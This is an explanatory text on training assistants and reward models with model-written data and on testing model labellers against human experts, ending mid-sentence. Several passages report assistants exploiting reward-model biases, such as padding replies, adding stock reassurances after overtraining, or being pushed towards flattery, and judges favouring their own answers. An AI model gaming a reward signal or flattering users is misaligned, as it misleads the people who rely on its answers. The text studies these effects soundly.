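An assistant that replies to customers has to write something new each time, whereas a classifier chooses from a fixed list of labels. Developers train assistants on two kinds of data, and language models now write both. The first is requests paired with answers, and the assistant learns to imitate the answers. The second is judgments about which of two answers is better. Developers usually use these judgments to train a reward model, which can score any answer, and then train the assistant to write answers that score highly.

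### From 175 tasks to 52,445

In *Self-Instruct*, Wang, Kordi and colleagues (2022) started with a pool of 175 tasks that they and their labmates had written, each with one worked example. They expanded the pool using GPT-3, which could continue a text but had not been trained to follow instructions. At each step they prompted GPT-3 with eight instructions from the pool, six written by people and two by the model, and had it add new ones. GPT-3 then wrote an input and an answer for each new task. For classification tasks it wrote the answer first, because otherwise the inputs mostly fitted one label. For example, it usually wrote correct sentences when the task was to check for grammatical errors.

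A program discarded instructions that shared too much wording with an existing one, and examples that gave different answers to the same input. The remaining tasks went back into the pool. The process ended with 52,445 instructions and 82,439 examples.

One of the researchers then checked 200 randomly chosen instructions, with one example each.

| Question | Yes |
|---|---|
| Does the instruction describe a valid task? | 92% |
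| Is the input appropriate? | 79% |
| Is the answer correct and acceptable? | 58% |
| Are all three valid? | 54% |

The last figure comes from a sample of 200, so its margin of error is about seven percentage points. Even at the top of that range, well over a third of the examples had something wrong with them. Checking only the instructions would have made the dataset seem much better than it was.

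### Why training on wrong answers still helped

Training on this data raised GPT-3's score on 119 unfamiliar tasks from 6.8 to 39.9 out of 100, measured by overlap with reference answers. InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had trained on human-written data, scored 40.8. Wang and colleagues also wrote 252 practical requests, such as drafting emails, and rated the models' replies themselves. They judged the self-trained model's replies acceptable only about 5 percentage points less often than InstructGPT's.

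Before this training, GPT-3 usually produced irrelevant or repetitive text and did not stop at the right point. Most of the faulty examples were in the right format or partly correct, so they could still teach it to respond to instructions. An example that names the wrong capital city in one short sentence still shows that such a question calls for one short sentence, and GPT-3 had presumably learned the capitals already. This defence of noisy answers is much weaker today, because current models already follow instructions. A telephone company that trains a model on its refund rules needs the examples to state those rules correctly, and a physician needs to check a medical assistant's answers.

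Adding more data of the same quality helped little beyond about 16,000 instructions. The researchers then kept the instructions and inputs but had a later version of InstructGPT rewrite all the answers. The model trained on the rewritten answers did 10% better in their ratings. Some of this gain may come from copying a stronger model's way of answering rather than from correcting errors, because the researchers didn't separate the two effects. *REFINE-AF* (2025) instead added automated feedback to the process for three small open models, and outperformed the original method in most task categories.

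### How a preference becomes a score

Judging two answers is often easier than writing a good one. To turn such judgments into scores, developers generally use the Bradley–Terry model, in which the difference between two scores determines how likely the first answer is to win:

probability that A beats B = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

Equal scores give a probability of 0.5, a lead of one point gives 0.73 and a lead of two points gives 0.88. Training adjusts the reward model until it assigns high probabilities to the choices in the data. The assistant then writes many answers, the reward model scores them, and further training makes high-scoring answers more likely. A penalty keeps the assistant from becoming too different from the model it was before this further training.

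People originally supplied the judgments. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) at Anthropic replaced human judgments of harmlessness with a model's. They wrote 16 principles. One was to prefer the reply that a "wise, ethical, polite and friendly person" would be more likely to give. An assistant trained only to be helpful first answered requests designed to provoke harmful replies. It then criticised and rewrote each answer four times, each time using a randomly chosen principle. Training on the rewritten answers produced a less harmful assistant.

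That assistant wrote two replies to each of 182,831 provocative requests, about three-quarters of which were model-written. Another model received each pair with one of the principles and chose the better reply. The researchers used its probabilities for the two replies, such as 0.6 and 0.4, as the labels, because rounding them to 1 and 0 gave much worse results. They trained the reward model on these labels together with 135,296 human comparisons of helpfulness.

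Crowd workers judged the resulting assistant less harmful than one trained on human labels for both purposes. However, the comparison favoured the model's labels, because the human labels dated from a time when workers had rewarded evasive replies, and the instructions for the final test told workers to prefer replies that explained their objections. Some of the improvement therefore came from better instructions. Written principles are easy to change, which is an advantage because a new policy can make a hundred thousand human judgments obsolete.

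### Model and human preferences compared

In *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, Lee, Phatale and colleagues at Google (2023) trained the same small model with preferences from either people or PaLM 2 Large, a Google model of the time, and had people judge the results. For summaries and helpful replies, the table shows how often the judges preferred the trained model's text to the starting model's. The adjusted figures estimate how often they would have preferred it if both texts had been equally long. For harmlessness, the table shows the share of replies that the judges considered harmless, which was 64% for the starting model.

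| Task | Human preferences | Model preferences |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries | 73% | 71% |
| Summaries, adjusted for length | 61% | 59% |
| Helpful replies | 64% | 63% |
| Helpful replies, adjusted for length | 61% | 61% |
| Harmless replies | 76% | 88% |

The differences on the first two tasks were too small to be meaningful, and the model's labels cost less than a tenth as much. Adjusting for length removes about half of the apparent improvement in the summaries, so it matters more than the choice of labeller.

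PaLM 2 agreed with the human choice between two summaries 78% of the time, and people agree with each other on such summaries 73% to 77% of the time. Lee and colleagues kept only pairs on which the human annotator was confident, and those were probably easier, so the comparison may overstate how well the model matches human judgment.

Reward models trained on PaLM 2's labels predicted human preferences less accurately than those trained on human labels, by 2 to 8 percentage points, but they produced assistants that were as good or better. In a further test with two sets of model labels for summaries, the more accurate reward model produced the worse summariser. The accuracy of a reward model is therefore only a rough guide to the quality of the assistant, so a company that buys preference labels has to test the finished assistant with people.

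Simply pooling human and model preferences brought no benefit. An assistant trained on both beat the starting model 71% of the time, compared with 74% for one trained on human preferences alone, a difference that could be due to chance.

### Sending the hard pairs to people

Newer methods are more selective about which pairs people label. *Don't Count the Edits, Judge by the Outcome Alone* (2026) used three model judges to compare corrections of ungrammatical text, then had four people check 50 pairs on which the judges were unanimous and 50 on which they had split. Where the people reached a consensus, the model label matched it in 24 of 31 unanimous pairs (77.4%) and 11 of 19 split pairs (57.9%). The gap is uncertain because these samples are small. Labels from a split vote were not clearly better than a coin toss, and nearly a quarter of these unanimous labels disagreed with the consensus.

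*RLTHF* (Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025) used a reward model to find doubtful labels. GPT-4o first labelled all the pairs, and the researchers trained a reward model on its choices. They then calculated each pair's margin, which is the score of the answer GPT-4o chose minus the score of the one it rejected. They kept labels with a large positive margin, which fit the pattern of the others, and reversed those with a strongly negative margin, which contradicted it. People labelled pairs in between, starting with those closest to the reversed ones. For the next round of training, the researchers left out many of the remaining doubtful pairs, repeated the human-labelled ones several times to give them more weight, and trained a new reward model.

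On a collection of dialogues, agreement with the reference labels rose from 74.7% for GPT-4o to 89.6% when people labelled 6% of the pairs. On a collection of summaries, it rose from 78.8% to 88.0% when they labelled 7%. Spreading the same number of human labels at random raised agreement much less. In a separate test on the dialogues, five rounds without human labels reached only 75.7%. Adding the human labels without repeating them or leaving out doubtful pairs reached 75.8%, while the full method reached 87.7%.

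The reference labels were probably cleaner than most human judgments. Reward models that Lee and colleagues trained on human labels for closely related data matched other human labels only 72% to 79% of the time, and people disagree often enough that a figure near 90% is hard to reach. Xu and colleagues also report that assistants trained on their mixed labels beat those trained only on human labels, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet judged that comparison.

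The method can also miss consistent biases in the labels. If GPT-4o consistently prefers the longer of two replies, the reward model learns that pattern, and the affected pairs get large positive margins, which makes them look like the easiest pairs in the dataset. The researchers guard against a badly misdirected model by having people check a sample of such pairs, but the sample is less than 0.1% of the data.

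Selecting only confident labels carries the same risk. In *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026), a model with 125 million parameters labelled pairs for a student ten times its size. The student scored 67.7 when trained on the 30% of labels the small model was most confident about, 65.9 when trained on all of the small model's labels, and 64.4 when trained on human labels. A separate reward model produced these scores, so they do not establish that people would prefer the student's responses.

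The largest of these projects is *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), which started from 40 million preference pairs in public collections and kept 26 million. People first verified a core set. Language models then labelled further pairs, with similar human-verified pairs in the prompt as examples. The researchers trained a reward model on the model labels, tested it on the human ones, and used its mistakes to choose what to label next. They fetched up to eight similar new pairs for each human-verified pair the reward model got wrong, and one if it gave the correct preference a probability of 0.9. After eight rounds and about a million pairs, models sorted the rest without human help.

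Liu and colleagues measured how much each kind of filtering helped in the first round. Filtering by language models alone raised the reward model's average benchmark score by 0.1 points, which could be chance, while human filtering raised it by 2.3 points. Including similar human-verified pairs in the language models' prompts raised the score 0.9 points above plain model labelling. Adding 12 million unfiltered pairs brought no improvement over the initial reward model.

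How much the human annotators improved the score depended on what they had to work with. When they saw only the conversation and the two answers, the score rose by 0.4 points. It rose by 1.1 when they also had notes on the task and on what a good answer required, and by 3.2 when they could use search engines, code execution and language models as well. Most of the benefit came from giving people the means to check an answer, so a company that pays for quick human opinions probably won't get the same result.

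A small human-labelled set can also correct the training itself. In *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback*, Xia, Xia and colleagues (2026) measured how much the training loss changed when human labels replaced model labels on the same pairs, then adjusted the loss on the full dataset by that difference. They tested this by training a small model to continue film reviews positively. They reversed 40% of the preference labels, then restored the correct ones for a fifth of the pairs. The trained model's text was more positive than the starting model's 84% of the time with ordinary training on the mixture, 93% with the correction and 96% with all the correct labels. The reversals were random, and the "human" labels came from GPT-4o mini, so the test doesn't establish how well the correction handles a real judge's systematic errors.

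### Biases that a reward model inherits

A classifier trained on a teacher's labels repeats the teacher's mistakes at roughly the teacher's rate. An assistant trained against a reward model can do worse, because training reinforces whatever scores highly. Suppose a reward model gives a correct reply one point more than a wrong one, but also adds 0.1 points for every sentence. A wrong reply with eleven extra sentences then scores higher than a correct one. Bai and colleagues saw something similar when they trained for too long: their assistant began adding stock reassurances, such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for", to most replies to provocative requests.

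A preference for longer responses is the best-documented bias. In *MTalk-Bench* (2025), a comparison of spoken dialogue systems, model judges favoured longer responses by 17.3% and human judges by 12.9%, so replacing the model with people would remove only part of the bias. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) reports that the chosen answers in preference datasets tend to be the longer ones, so a reward model trained on them can learn to treat length as a sign of quality.

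RM-Bench measures how far style can mislead a reward model by varying the style of right and wrong answers. The better answer has the more attractive style in the easy condition, and the worse answer has it in the hard condition. Liu and colleagues compared their 8-billion-parameter model with older ones.

| Reward model | Easy | Hard |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork Gemma 27B, the company's earlier model | 88.9% | 42.1% |
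| Llama-3.1-Nemotron 70B | 92.2% | 47.8% |
| INF-ORM 70B | 92.1% | 54.0% |
| Skywork V2 8B | 97.0% | 86.5% |

Guessing would score 50%, so on hard pairs the first two models chose the worse answer more than half the time. The newest model's much smaller gap suggests that careful data can remove much of this bias. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of human checking, because the newest model also had far more data.

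Judges also favour answers because of their position in the prompt. When Lee and colleagues swapped the order of two summaries, PaLM 2 Large chose the same position both times in 18% of cases, and the smallest version in 56%. The large model mostly favoured the first summary, while the smaller ones mostly favoured the second. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) notes that this bias is strongest when the two answers are close in quality, which is also when a label is most informative.

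Position bias is easier to deal with than length bias. Lee and colleagues asked for each judgment in both orders and averaged the results. Even without averaging, random ordering turns the bias into random error, since many reward models score one answer at a time and never receive the order. Length and style, however, are part of the answer, so a reward model can learn to reward them. Fixed ordering would be a serious mistake, because if the telephone company always put its new assistant's reply first, a judge that favoured the first position would appear to prefer the new assistant.

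Some language models favour their own answers when they act as judges. *Play Favorites* (2025) compared model ratings with human ratings of the same answers and found that GPT models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet overrated their own answers. GPT and Claude models also overrated answers from related models. Adjusting for answer length barely changed these results. Llama 3 8B, however, underrated its own answers on faithfulness to the source. A judge from a different company than the assistant is still safer.

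Removing one bias can strengthen another. *Reward Bias Substitution* argues that if a reward model relies on several superficial features that tend to occur together, such as length and agreement with the user, penalising length alone pushes the assistant towards the others. Human labels don't reliably prevent this, because people reward flattery too.

These biases are fairly easy to test for, unlike traits that a student model can pick up from harmless-looking data. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) covers 12 of them and counts only cases the judge originally got right, which separates bias from error. The telephone company could take 200 pairs its judge had decided correctly, pad the worse reply in each without adding information, and count how many decisions change.

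### A safety classifier

Companies also use model-written data to train classifiers that screen requests to an assistant. The classifier in *A Lightweight Explainable Guardrail for Prompt Safety* (2026) labels a request as safe or unsafe and marks the words that make it unsafe. Its developers used word labels from a language model to train the word marking, and tested it on words that people had marked. These are its F1 scores, out of 100, for four kinds of unsafe request.

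| Kind of request | Recognising the request | Marking the words |
|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | 98.9 | 70.3 |
| Harmful misinformation | 97.7 | 70.3 |
| Fraud and other illegal activities | 89.9 | 76.8 |
| Copyright violations | 87.3 | 47.7 |

The classifier was much better at recognising an unsafe request than at marking the same words people had marked, so a reviewer shouldn't treat the words it marks as a full explanation. Every category in the table is a kind of unsafe request, so a reader can learn little from these scores about how often the classifier would block harmless customers.

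The developers also tried word labels from three small models, counting a word as unsafe only if all three marked it. A classifier trained on those labels matched the human markings much less well. The rule is strict, because a word goes unmarked if even one model misses it.

Human checks of safety training data can be very small. For *Guardian-as-an-Advisor* (2026), a doctoral student and an undergraduate in computer science each reviewed 128 items from a safety dataset. The doctoral student agreed with all 128 labels and the undergraduate with 127. Even a sample of 128 with no errors is compatible with an error rate of about 2.3% in the whole dataset. A sample of this size also can't give separate error rates for rare kinds of harm, which may have few or no items in it.

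*Lightweight Safety Guardrails via Synthetic Data and RL-guided Adversarial Training* (2025) uses several language models to filter its generated examples by vote. The filter removes examples labelled unsafe if the models don't classify them as unsafe. This removes harmless texts that were mislabelled, but also unsafe texts that the models miss, which are the examples the classifier most needs. Someone would have to read a sample of the discarded texts to estimate how many of each there were.

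## Measuring agreement with experts before the model labels alone

Before the telephone company lets a model label messages on its own, it can test the model on messages its experts have already labelled. The model's rate of agreement with the experts is hard to interpret unless the company also knows how often the experts agree with each other. Suppose the model and an expert agree on 80% of messages. If two experts agree with each other on 82%, the model does about as well as another expert would, but if they agree on 97%, it does much worse.

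### Designing the comparison

At least two experts independently label the same messages. The model labels them too, using the same guidelines and list of categories. The experts shouldn't see the model's labels before choosing their own, because people tend to move towards an answer they have been shown. The messages should be a random sample of those the model will label later, since a model can do well on short, clear messages and badly on long ones.

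Raw agreement looks too high when a category is rare, so the company needs kappa as well. *Auto-Features* (Ventirozos, Nteka and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from car adverts. An annotator who always answered "no" when asked whether a phrase referred to a particular feature would agree with a typical colleague on 92% of decisions, but their kappa would be 0.

A model can have a good kappa on the whole dataset and still fail on one category, so the company needs a separate result for each category. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) compared models with people who had scored photographs of skin lesions. The models did well enough on colour but worse on asymmetry and irregular borders. Good agreement on one task also doesn't guarantee good agreement on a similar one. In the tests by Tseng and colleagues, Gemini 1.5 Pro matched the experts'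 labels on 84% of items in one legal dataset and 43% in another.

The company will probably try several prompts, and it should test whether the model is good enough on different messages from the ones it used to compare them. Suppose ten prompts are all 80% accurate and the company scores each on 100 messages. If the prompts make independent errors, the best one will score about 86% by luck. Real prompts make many of the same errors, so the inflation is usually smaller, but testing the chosen prompt on new messages avoids it.

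Differences between prompts can also be real and large. In *Challenges in annotations by humans and LLMs*, Imamovic, Knierim and colleagues (2026) tried three prompts for labelling opinions in TED talks and got F1 scores from 0.24 to 0.49. The researchers excluded the sentences used in this test from their final comparison. In *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research*, Camuffo, Gambardella and colleagues (2026) report that choices such as the model and the wording of the prompt shifted results by 12 to 85 percentage points. They warn researchers against trying prompts until one produces the result they want.

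### The alternative annotator test

Comparing two agreement scores doesn't show whether the difference is due to chance, or how large a shortfall is acceptable. Calderon and colleagues designed the alternative annotator test to give a yes-or-no answer on whether a model can replace human annotators. The test needs at least three human annotators and usually 50 to 100 items.

The researcher first leaves out one annotator. For each item, the researcher calculates what share of the remaining annotators chose the same label as the model, and what share chose the same label as the person left out. Whichever of the two has the higher share gets a point, and both get a point if they tie. The researcher then averages the points over all items to get a rate for the model and a rate for the person.

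Because the model is cheaper, its rate may fall short of the person's by a margin, ε. Calderon and colleagues suggest 0.2 if the annotators are experts, 0.15 if they are skilled workers such as trained students, and 0.1 if they are crowd workers. The model beats the person if the data give good evidence that

model's rate > person's rate − ε

The researcher repeats this for every annotator, and the model passes if it beats at least half of them.

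Suppose experts A, B and C have each labelled the same 100 messages as complaints or not, and the model has labelled them too.

| Who agrees | Messages |
|---|---|
| All three experts and the model | 65 |
| All three experts, but not the model | 15 |
| The model and two experts, but not A | 9 |
| The model and two experts, but not B | 6 |
| The model and two experts, but not C | 2 |
| The model and one expert, against the other two | 3 |

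Leave out A first. The model matches B and C less well than A does only on the 15 messages where it disagrees with all three experts, so its rate is 85%. A matches them less well than the model does only on the nine messages where A alone disagrees, so A's rate is 91%. The other 76 messages are ties. The gap is six points, well inside the margin of 20, but a sample of 100 might be a lucky one. A t-test checks for this:

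t = (gap − ε) ÷ (s ÷ √n)

Here n is the number of messages and s is the standard deviation of their values, where a message counts as +1 if only the person got a point, −1 if only the model did and 0 for a tie. For A, s is 0.489, so t = (0.06 − 0.20) ÷ 0.049 = −2.9. The p-value is 0.003, so if the true gap were 20 points, about three samples in a thousand would be at least this favourable to the model.

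| Expert left out | Model's rate | Expert's rate | Gap | p-value | Model beats expert? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 85% | 91% | 6 points | 0.003 | Yes |
| B | 85% | 94% | 9 points | 0.008 | Yes |
| C | 85% | 98% | 13 points | 0.039 | No |

A p-value of 0.039 would normally count as significant, since the usual limit is 0.05. But running three tests makes it more likely that at least one will look significant by chance, so Calderon and colleagues apply the Benjamini–Yekutieli correction. With three annotators, it compares the smallest p-value with 0.009, the next with 0.018 and the largest with 0.027. The model therefore beats A and B but not C, and it passes because that is more than half of the annotators.

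A model can pass this test and still be worse than the experts. Here the model agrees with the majority of experts on 82 messages. If a different expert was outvoted in each of the three cases in the last row of the first table, A agrees with the majority on 90 messages, B on 93 and C on 97, although each expert's own vote helps to form that majority. The model passes because the margin is 0.2, and with a margin of 0.15 it would not beat any of the three.

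The company should therefore justify its choice of margin, and make that choice before seeing the results. In the experiments by Calderon and colleagues, models almost always passed with a margin above 0.3 and almost always failed with one below 0.05. Their suggested margin is largest when the model replaces experts, because experts cost the most. But experts also tend to label the texts on which mistakes have serious consequences, which is a good reason to choose a smaller margin. A smaller margin requires more labels. With a margin of 0.2, models that could pass usually did so with fewer than 100 items, while a margin of 0.1 typically required 100 to 150. A trial on 30 records, like the one that made a teacher look too good in the study of software flaws, is too small for either margin.

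Rare categories cause problems for this test too. Experts gave 89% of the news summaries in one dataset the top score for factual consistency. A model that always gave the top score would tie with the left-out expert on at least 89% of the summaries and pass. Calderon and colleagues correct for this by weighting each item by the inverse of how common its majority label is, so that each label has the same total weight. The correction makes the sample less informative. If 10 of 100 messages contain a legal threat, each threat gets a weight of 10 and each other message a weight of 1.11, and the effective sample size is only 36 messages. A company that cares about a rare category has to collect more expert-labeled examples of it.

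A model also passes the test more easily when the annotators are poor. Calderon and colleagues therefore ask researchers to report who the annotators were and how well they agreed. If the company has only one expert, it can recruit several non-experts and test whether the model matches the expert better than they do. The result helps the company decide who should label the remaining messages, but careless recruits would make almost any model look good.

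### Testing without the same annotators throughout

The alternative annotator test needs at least 30 labels from each person to compare that person with the model. Many projects can't meet this requirement, because crowd workers may stop after a few items and published datasets often leave out who gave which label. *ALTRA-TEST* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) describes a test that needs at least three human labels for each item but doesn't use the annotators' identities. Eleven of the 20 datasets collected for the paper did not meet the requirements of earlier tests.

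AltRA-Test measures what happens to agreement when the model takes one person's place. A program draws a random sample of the items, as large as the original set, in which some items appear more than once and others not at all. It picks three human labels for each item and calculates Krippendorff's alpha. It then replaces one of the three labels, chosen at random, with the model's and calculates alpha again. The program repeats all this several hundred times, which shows how much the result depends on the particular items and labels. The model passes if, in at least 95% of the repetitions,

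alpha with the model + 0.1 × (1 − alpha without it) > alpha without it

The second term is the margin, which allows disagreement to grow by a tenth. If people reach an alpha of 0.60, their disagreement is 0.40 and the margin is 0.04, so alpha has to stay above about 0.56 when the model is included. If people reach 0.90, it has to stay above 0.89.

Omar and colleagues checked AltRA-Test on simulated data, where they knew the correct labels and each annotator's error rate. Models that were more accurate than the human annotators passed 88% of the time with 100 items and 98% with 200. Less accurate models passed less than 5% of the time. In simulations where the alternative annotator test could also be used, AltRA-Test accepted more of the better models than that test did, at the same rate of wrong acceptances.

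They then tested 18 models on 20 real datasets of text, images, audio and video. With a standard prompt asking for step-by-step reasoning, the models passed in 71 of 201 combinations of model and dataset. When the researchers used the best of up to five prompting methods for each combination, the number rose to 95. Some of the extra passes may be luck, because the researchers used the same items to choose the method and to judge whether the model passed. The dataset mattered more than the model. All 11 models tested on opinions in restaurant reviews passed, but none passed on a dataset about loneliness, where people reached an alpha of 0.90 and replacing one of them with the best model lowered it to 0.61.

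One of the image datasets also had reliable correct labels, which allowed a check on real data. Nine combinations of model and prompting method were at least as accurate as the average person, and eight of them passed. None of the 36 less accurate combinations passed.

Neither test can detect errors that the model and the people share. If the company's experts and the model all label "I'll be taking this further with your manager" as a legal threat, contrary to the guidelines, they agree and the model passes. Somebody has to check the labels against the guidelines to find such an error.

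A pass also means little when people barely agree. If a model answered at random, two of the three pairs of labels in each set would include its answer, so alpha would fall to about a third of its original value. An alpha of 0.60 would fall to 0.20, far below the 0.56 needed to pass. An alpha of 0.10 would fall to about 0.03, but the margin would be 0.09, so any alpha above 0.01 would pass. In the simulations, random models began to pass once human agreement was below 0.1. Omar and colleagues recommend using the test only when alpha is at least 0.2.

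Finally, a model can agree well with the annotators as a whole but not with some group among them. In a dataset on the safety of chatbot replies, four models passed the test when each used its best prompting method. Omar and colleagues then ran the test separately for 13 groups defined by age, education, gender and race. Only one model passed in every group, and the other three failed among Latinx annotators. A model is more likely to fail by chance in 13 tests than in one, so these failures are a reason to look at the labels before drawing a conclusion.

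### A corpus of car adverts

*Auto-Features*, a project of Manchester Metropolitan University and the car marketplace Autotrader UK, shows how these principles work in practice. Each advert in the dataset comes with a catalogue of about 150 features that the exact model of car may have. The task is to find each phrase in the advert that mentions a feature and link it to the catalogue. A phrase can match several entries, because catalogues list some features twice under different names and list others as part of packs.

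More than 40 students did the human labelling, and they weren't required to know about cars. They first corrected phrases that an earlier Gemini model had marked, then linked each phrase to a list of about 16 candidate features. Ventirozos and colleagues had Gemini 3.6 Flash repeat the linking for 1,301 phrases with the same lists. Kappa was 0.682 between the model and the students, and 0.641 between students.

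The students' figure covers only the 108 phrases that more than one student linked, while the model's covers all 1,301, which may have been easier. The 95% confidence interval for the students' kappa runs from 0.549 to 0.725, which includes the model's kappa. Ventirozos and colleagues conclude only that the model is as reliable as one more human annotator. Comparing the model with the students on the same 108 phrases would have supported that conclusion better. Nearly all of those phrases had just two human labels, too few for AltRA-Test. Because the annotators were students, the result doesn't show how the model compares with people who know cars.

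The researchers also developed their prompt on the same 1,301 phrases they used to evaluate it. This probably did little harm here, because changing the prompt had raised F1 only from 0.679 to 0.702. When the model later labelled all 5,440 phrases that students had linked, kappa was 0.687, almost the same as before.

The average hides a weakness. The table shows how often the model chose exactly the same set of features as the student.

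| Features the student linked | Exact agreement |
|---|---|
| None | 82.3% |
| One | 74.2% |
| Two or three | 34.1% |
| Four or more | 13.8% |

Exact agreement is harder to reach with several features, since a single extra or missing choice counts as a disagreement. About a fifth of the phrases had more than one link. The researchers found that most disagreements on these phrases came from students who had added features the advert only implied, or had chosen wrong ones. The model's labels therefore have the least support on these phrases, though the low agreement doesn't show that the model was wrong. The telephone company might also find low agreement on messages that belong in two categories, and could keep those for its experts.

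Ventirozos and colleagues also used the model to check the students. They had planned to exclude anyone who agreed poorly with both the model and the other students, but this rule excluded nobody, because few phrases had two human labels. After reading every affected record, they removed two sets of labels for poor agreement with the model alone. The annotator who produced one set had linked "Alarm" to a power socket and a leather steering wheel, so the decision looks right. As a general method, though, this is circular, because removing people who disagree with a model raises the model's agreement with those who remain. The agreement study therefore has to come first, as it did here.

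The model then linked 9,627 phrases that no student had linked. This was harder than the task in the agreement study because the model chose from an average of 93 candidates instead of about 16. A program checked every link against the candidate list and found only three invented features in the 10,928 records the model had labelled for this part of the dataset. A link to a real feature can still be wrong, so Ventirozos and colleagues had Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6 Astra each judge 1,445 of the new links. Claude rejected 1.5% of them and GPT rejected 2.3%. The instructions were lenient, and neither judge looked for missing links. Missing links were probably the larger problem, since the model had found only 63% of the students' links in the agreement study, while 79% of the links it made matched theirs.

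### What the student's score leaves out

A small student model, Qwen3.5 with 4 billion parameters, was then trained on the model-labelled adverts alone. It reached an F1 of 55.2% on 210 adverts that only people had labelled, and 68.4% on other adverts labelled by its teacher. A company that tested only on the teacher's labels would have overestimated how well the student matched human labels.

Some of the 13-point difference may exist because the two test sets contained different adverts. Ventirozos and colleagues found that rare features were about equally common in both sets, so their frequency doesn't explain the difference. Scoring both sets of labels on the same adverts would have shown whether the choice of adverts mattered.

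The teacher's own labels scored 70.2% against the human ones, 15 points more than the student's. The student had the harder task, so this gap doesn't measure how much it lost in copying its teacher. The student had to find each phrase in the advert, while the teacher only had to link phrases that people had already marked.

The human labels contained errors too. The researchers examined 60 disagreements between the student and the human labels, and traced about a third to errors in the human labels. In one, an annotator had linked "DAB Radio" to an orange exterior styling pack, which the student rightly had not. In another, the student had linked the word "Immobiliser" to the immobiliser, which the annotators had missed. The student is therefore better than the 55.2% figure indicates. Because the researchers examined only 60 cases, the true share of disagreements caused by errors in the human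 labels could be anywhere from about a fifth to just under half.

An audit of this kind can only raise the student's score. It covers only the cases where the student and the human labels differ, so it misses cases where they agree but are both wrong. To estimate the accuracy of the human labels, the researchers would also have to check a random sample of the cases where the two agree.

### When the experts disagree

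Expert labels are the standard in all these comparisons, so it matters why experts disagree. Often one of them has missed something. In the car adverts, Ventirozos and colleagues compared 118 pairs of answers from two students and found that 56 pairs differed. In 53 of these, one student had linked features that the other had left out. The students had chosen different features in only three. The dataset still treats every feature that nobody linked as absent, so a model loses points for finding features the annotators missed.

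Other disagreements come from the task. Imamovic and colleagues studied evaluative language, the ways speakers express feelings and opinions. Twenty-four linguistics students labelled sentences from TED talks after a semester of training. They marked whether each sentence was evaluative and, if so, whether it expressed a feeling, judged a person's behaviour or assessed a thing. A senior researcher labelled 440 of the sentences, and these labels served as the reference. The table gives the average alpha.

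| Who is compared | Evaluative or not | Feeling | Behaviour | Thing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two students | 0.38 | 0.23 | 0.19 | 0.20 |
| Two students and the researcher | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.16 | 0.25 |
| Qwen and the researcher | 0.35 | 0.40 | 0.23 | 0.33 |
| Llama and the researcher | 0.30 | 0.47 | 0.23 | 0.33 |
| Mistral and the researcher | 0.30 | 0.37 | 0.33 | 0.30 |

On the three kinds of evaluation, all the models have higher scores than the students, but the comparison is uneven, because the second row measures agreement within a group of three, including agreement between the two students. None of the scores is high, and Imamovic and colleagues concluded that neither the human labels nor the models' were reliable enough to train a classifier, and that each new task of this kind needs its own check. Their description of the models' performance as comparable to a senior researcher's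 is harder to accept, because only one senior researcher labelled the sentences, and a second might have agreed with the first no better than the models did.

Some of the disagreement arose because the guidelines did not specify whether to label what a sentence states or what it implies, so two careful students could give different answers. But even complete guidelines might not have produced one right answer for every sentence. One student read "I think it's been a weird 100 years" as an assessment of the century, and another read it as a judgment of people. Imamovic and colleagues preferred the first reading but accepted that the second was defensible, and they doubt that every sentence has a single true label.

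For such a sentence, the reference label records one reader's choice or the most common one, which doesn't establish that the other answers are wrong. If two of three experts choose one label, a model that agrees with the third loses a point for a reading that a qualified person shares. The alternative annotator test also favors the majority's answer, since a model that always matched the majority would get the best possible score.

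Whether this is a problem depends on what the labels are for. If the telephone company uses the labels only to decide which team replies, it can write a rule for borderline messages and have everyone, including the model, follow it. But if it wants to know how angry its customers sound to different people, a rule would remove the information it wants. For that purpose, Omar and colleagues offer a stricter version of AltRA-Test, in which a model also fails if it makes the labels much more uniform than people's. Most of the models that passed the ordinary version raised agreement. Camuffo and colleagues advise against using model labels at all where disagreement between experts is itself meaningful.

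## How experts review a dataset before it is used

A model that agreed well with experts in a trial will still make mistakes in the data it later produces. Generated questions and answers may have no human labels to compare with. Someone qualified therefore has to read some of the finished data. Experts are slow and expensive, so projects differ in how many items they read, whether a second person checks the first, and what happens to the errors they find. These choices are easy to compare across several medical datasets from 2026.

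### Prompts and a few samples

Review takes experts the least time when it happens before most of the data is generated. In *Fully Open Meditron*, Theimer-Lienhard, El-Amin and colleagues (2026) built training data for medical assistants, partly by having GPT-OSS-120B write exam questions, questions about clinical guidelines and descriptions of patients. Before the model wrote these in bulk, four physicians read the prompts and three sample question-and-answer pairs for each prompt template. They reviewed the samples independently and settled disagreements by discussion.

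The review led to four changes. The team refined the rules on "controversial" and "outdated" content so that the model would keep treatments that are still standard where resources are scarce. It required each case to state how the illness had progressed and where in the world the patient was. It allowed questions to contain realistic but misleading details, but required answers to rest strictly on evidence. It also excluded weak sources, such as the website WikiDoc, and wording that assumed an American setting.

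Changing a prompt is efficient because it affects every item the prompt later produces. The experts on the panel had worked in Europe, the United States and several African countries, so they could also notice biases that can't be seen in any single item. For example, one answer that recommends an expensive scan may be correct, but the dataset is biased if every answer assumes that a scanner is available.

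Three samples reveal very little about the error rate, though. If 40% of a template's outputs were wrong, three random ones would all be right 22% of the time (0.6³). Theimer-Lienhard and colleagues call their corpus clinician-audited, but the physicians checked the instructions and a few outputs, and nobody read most of the generated answers. An automatic check partly made up for this. When a question had a recorded answer, the model tried up to eight times to match it. This checks the final answer but not the explanation that leads to it, even though the student model learns from both.

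### What a random sample can measure

Suppose the telephone company has 50,000 model-labelled messages, and an expert checks 500 of them, chosen at random. This is an audit sample. If the expert finds 20 wrong labels, the estimated error rate is 20/500 = 4%. Another 500 messages would probably have given a slightly different figure, so the estimate needs an interval. A good one for low error rates is the Wilson interval, where p is the observed rate, n is the sample size and z is 1.96 for 95% confidence:

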